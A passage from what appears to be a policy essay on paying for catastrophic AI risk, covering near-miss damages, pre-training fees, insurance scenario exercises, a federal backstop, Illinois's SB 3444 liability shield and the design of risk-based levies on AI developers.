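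Large penalties for small accidents would also give developers a reason to hide them. Weil's proposal therefore needs strict reporting rules, with penalties for concealment larger than what a company could save by hiding an accident.

### If nobody is left to pay

The interviewer in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) objected that nobody can sue after the world has ended. Weil accepted that destroying the world would also be bad for the developer, but argued that this isn't enough of a deterrent, because the developer's own loss would be smaller than the loss of eight billion lives, and that the law should make up the difference. Near-miss damages are meant to do this by collecting money before a catastrophe, while courts can still order payment.

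Insurance, bonds and shared liability can't compensate anyone after extinction. They might still encourage precautions that also prevent it, since better containment protects against both small and large accidents. Trout's government fee can do more because the developer pays it before training the model. Trout acknowledges that the government couldn't pay out after extinction either, so in that case the fee works as a tax on risk rather than as insurance.

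But the right tax would be extremely hard to set. American regulators value a life saved at somewhat more than $10 million. Even at $10 million each, eight billion lives are worth $80,000 trillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would justify a fee of $80 billion for a single training run. If the chance were one in ten million, the fee would be $8 billion. Experts could easily disagree about the risk by a factor of ten, and almost no developer could afford the higher fee. That fee would work much like a ban, so it may be simpler to decide directly whether to allow the training run.

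### Can anyone estimate the risk?

Setting any of these charges requires judging the danger without a history of AI catastrophes. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose adapting an exercise from the terrorism insurance programme. Each year the US Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Insurers estimate the property damage, lost business and injury claims, then calculate how much they and the government would each pay.

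Carpenter and colleagues want exercises for AI similar to those in the terrorism programme, because insurers have actuaries and computer models that ordinary war games lack. Governments could also use the results to decide which precautions to take first. Participation in the terrorism exercises is compulsory for insurers with at least $10 million a year in relevant premiums, and at least 90 percent respond. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, estimated losses exceeded $240 billion. The programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

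This kind of estimate shows what a disaster would cost if it happened. To set a fee, an insurer also needs to know how likely the disaster is and which developer is most likely to cause it. A scenario in which AI agents shut down a power grid, for example, might cost the same whichever company had built them. The estimate is still worth making, especially at that price, but it can't be used to set the part of the charge that would reward developers for being careful.

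Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers would supply it either. Trout quotes their conclusion that insurers are "unlikely to price coverage for AI safety risks" in ways that make companies reduce those risks. Schwarcz and Wolff base this largely on cyber insurance. According to CSIS's summary of their 2025 study, cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security, and enforced their modest requirements inconsistently. They also reimbursed customers who paid ransoms, which may have helped finance further attacks.

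More recent evidence gives these critics some support. Agency Checklists (2026), an insurance news site, described a report that found insurers' checks had improved security little overall. Security chiefs did say the checks helped them argue for bigger budgets.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and they commonly require measures such as two-factor authentication. An insurer can also test an AI model by trying to make it misbehave, which is much cheaper and safer than trying to make a nuclear reactor fail. Even a crude premium could discourage risky growth, because a developer that pays more for every large deployment may deploy less, even if the insurer can't tell how carefully it tests.

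That is a reasonable defence of insurance as a way to limit activity, but it abandons much of the claim that insurance would make each activity safer. The evidence from nuclear plants is more encouraging than that from cyber insurance. However, nuclear inspectors examine a few similar kinds of machine that change slowly, whereas a frontier model may be obsolete before an insurer learns how it fails.

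Other critics think warnings about missing insurance are exaggerated. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that existing policies were already paying some AI claims and that a separate market would develop, as it did for cyber risks. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry see the warnings from Trout's employer as part of a campaign to sell new products. These critics may well be right about everyday AI accidents, but their objection has little force for catastrophes, where cover is scarce because insurers could lose so much.

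CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for those larger losses, but to gather data on AI incidents before activating it. Developers or their insurers would pay first, then the industry, and the government would cover only what remained. CSIS cites a rough version of this arrangement from Trout and colleagues, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars.

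The law would have to define precisely which AI failures the backstop covered. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years disputing whether the policies' exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. A similar dispute over whether an AI model had caused a disaster could leave victims waiting as long for compensation.

CSIS says that if private insurance develops as Abraham and Sharkey expect, the federal backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But the promise of a backstop may lead developers to take more risk even if nobody ever claims on it. If the government offered the top layer without charging for it, developers would have a free explicit guarantee in addition to the implicit one they already have.

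### Laws that would excuse the developer

Developers could also treat explicit cover as permission to cause harm. A developer that has paid its fee may think it owes the public nothing more, and legislators may be tempted to agree. California's SB 813, which failed in the 2026 session, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an approved private body. Weil argues that such protection replaces developers' incentive to reduce risk in any way that works with an incentive to do only what qualifies them for protection.

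Illinois's SB 3444 would go further by excusing developers from liability for the largest accidents. It applies to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, according to Quartz (2026). Covered accidents include those that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage. The bill would also cover cases where someone uses a model to develop a biological or nuclear weapon.

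The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) says that the developer would escape liability if it hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety plans and reports. BillTrack50, which follows state legislation, notes that a developer could instead agree to follow the European Union's safety rules or sign a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The bill would lapse if Congress passed overlapping rules.

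Under ordinary negligence law, a company can owe damages for carelessness that falls well short of recklessness. SB 3444 would remove that liability for the most damaging accidents. A developer that was careless but not reckless could be sued over an accident that did $900 million of property damage, but not over one that did $1 billion. Victims or the state would bear the larger loss, and the developer would pay nothing for the protection beyond the cost of writing its reports.

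OpenAI supported the bill, and its spokesperson said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while allowing people to use the technology. Weil told Fortune (2026) that the safety requirements were very weak and that developers would get "near total protection from liability" for extreme events in return. The reporting duties might do some good, but a state could impose them without taking away victims' right to sue.

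State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 on 4 February 2026, and it reached the Senate's committee on AI and social media two weeks later, according to PPC Land (2026). In July Illinois enacted a frontier AI law that requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. CSIS's account of that law doesn't mention a liability shield.

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed private organisations to audit how they manage risk. Weil criticises this approach because companies would typically choose and pay their own auditors, but does not claim that the bill would cap liability. Connecticut has approved a pilot in which certification would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it.

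Private contracts already limit some claims. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at the fees that customer paid over the previous twelve months, except for certain intellectual property claims. A hospital that never signed the contract could still sue, but it would have to win its case. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance probably won't work without liability, since a company that courts never hold responsible has little to insure. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, proposes strict liability, the rule that already applies to people who use dynamite or keep tigers. Friedman's scheme has the same weakness as insurance, because rivals can't take over a liability that no court has imposed.

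### Who should pay for the defences?

The money for resilience could come from ordinary taxes, a flat levy on developers, or a levy that varies with the risk each developer creates. A charge restores a developer's incentive to take care only if taking more care lowers the charge. The earlier example of the developer that could spend $5 billion on tests shows why.

Once public cyber defence blocks half of all accidents, the developer expects to lose $8 billion without the tests and $4 billion with them. The tests now cost more than they save, so the developer drops them. The table adds different ways of paying for the defence, with all amounts in billions of dollars.

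| Source of money | Developer's total cost without tests | With tests | Does it test? | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General tax | 8 | 9 | No | 30 |
| Flat levy of 2 | 10 | 11 | No | 30 |
| Levy of 3 without tests, 1 with them | 11 | 10 | Yes | 15 |

The flat levy makes the developer poorer without making it more careful. Trout makes the same criticism of compensation funds that rely on a fixed tax, such as the American oil spill fund, and thinks such funds make sense only alongside strict regulation. The resilience grants OpenAI makes through its Foundation have the same limitation.

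A flat levy can still affect what a developer releases if the developer must pay it for each new model. In the same example, a model that would earn $10 billion is worth releasing once public defence has cut the expected accident losses to $8 billion. A levy of $3 billion per release would make it unprofitable again. Like Trout's crude insurance premiums, the levy would discourage risky activity without rewarding tests.

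With the variable levy, only the difference between the two rates affects the decision to test. Charging $4 billion without tests and $2 billion with them would have the same effect on that decision as charging $3 billion and $1 billion, but would raise more money. Response teams need funding even if developers become very careful, so a government could combine a fixed charge, which keeps the teams running, with a surcharge for greater risk.

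A difference in the levy of just over $1 billion is enough to make this developer run the tests, but it doesn't reflect all the harm the tests prevent. The developer can pay only $800 billion of a $3 trillion accident, so $2.2 trillion falls on others. A levy that charged for this in full would be $22 billion without the tests and $11 billion with them. A real government would struggle to justify such exact figures, but even a much smaller difference could change close decisions.

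In practice, care is hard to measure. If the surcharge depended on a fixed set of tests, developers could learn to pass them while taking more risk elsewhere, as the American banks did with their capital ratios. If it rose with every reported incident, companies would report fewer. A better levy would charge more for hiding an incident or failing to correct its cause than for disclosing it. Independent evaluators would need access to the models, and the government should choose them and pay them from the levy so that their income didn't depend on pleasing the companies they assessed.

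Even a well-designed levy wouldn't reach a criminal using an old downloaded model, or a developer in a country that refused to collect it. Society needs defences against them too, but charging American developers for those defences would make them pay for risks they can't reduce, so general taxes are a sensible way to fund them. The levy should cover the risks that depend on a developer's own choices, such as how long it tests a model, how well it guards the model against theft and how much freedom it gives its agents.
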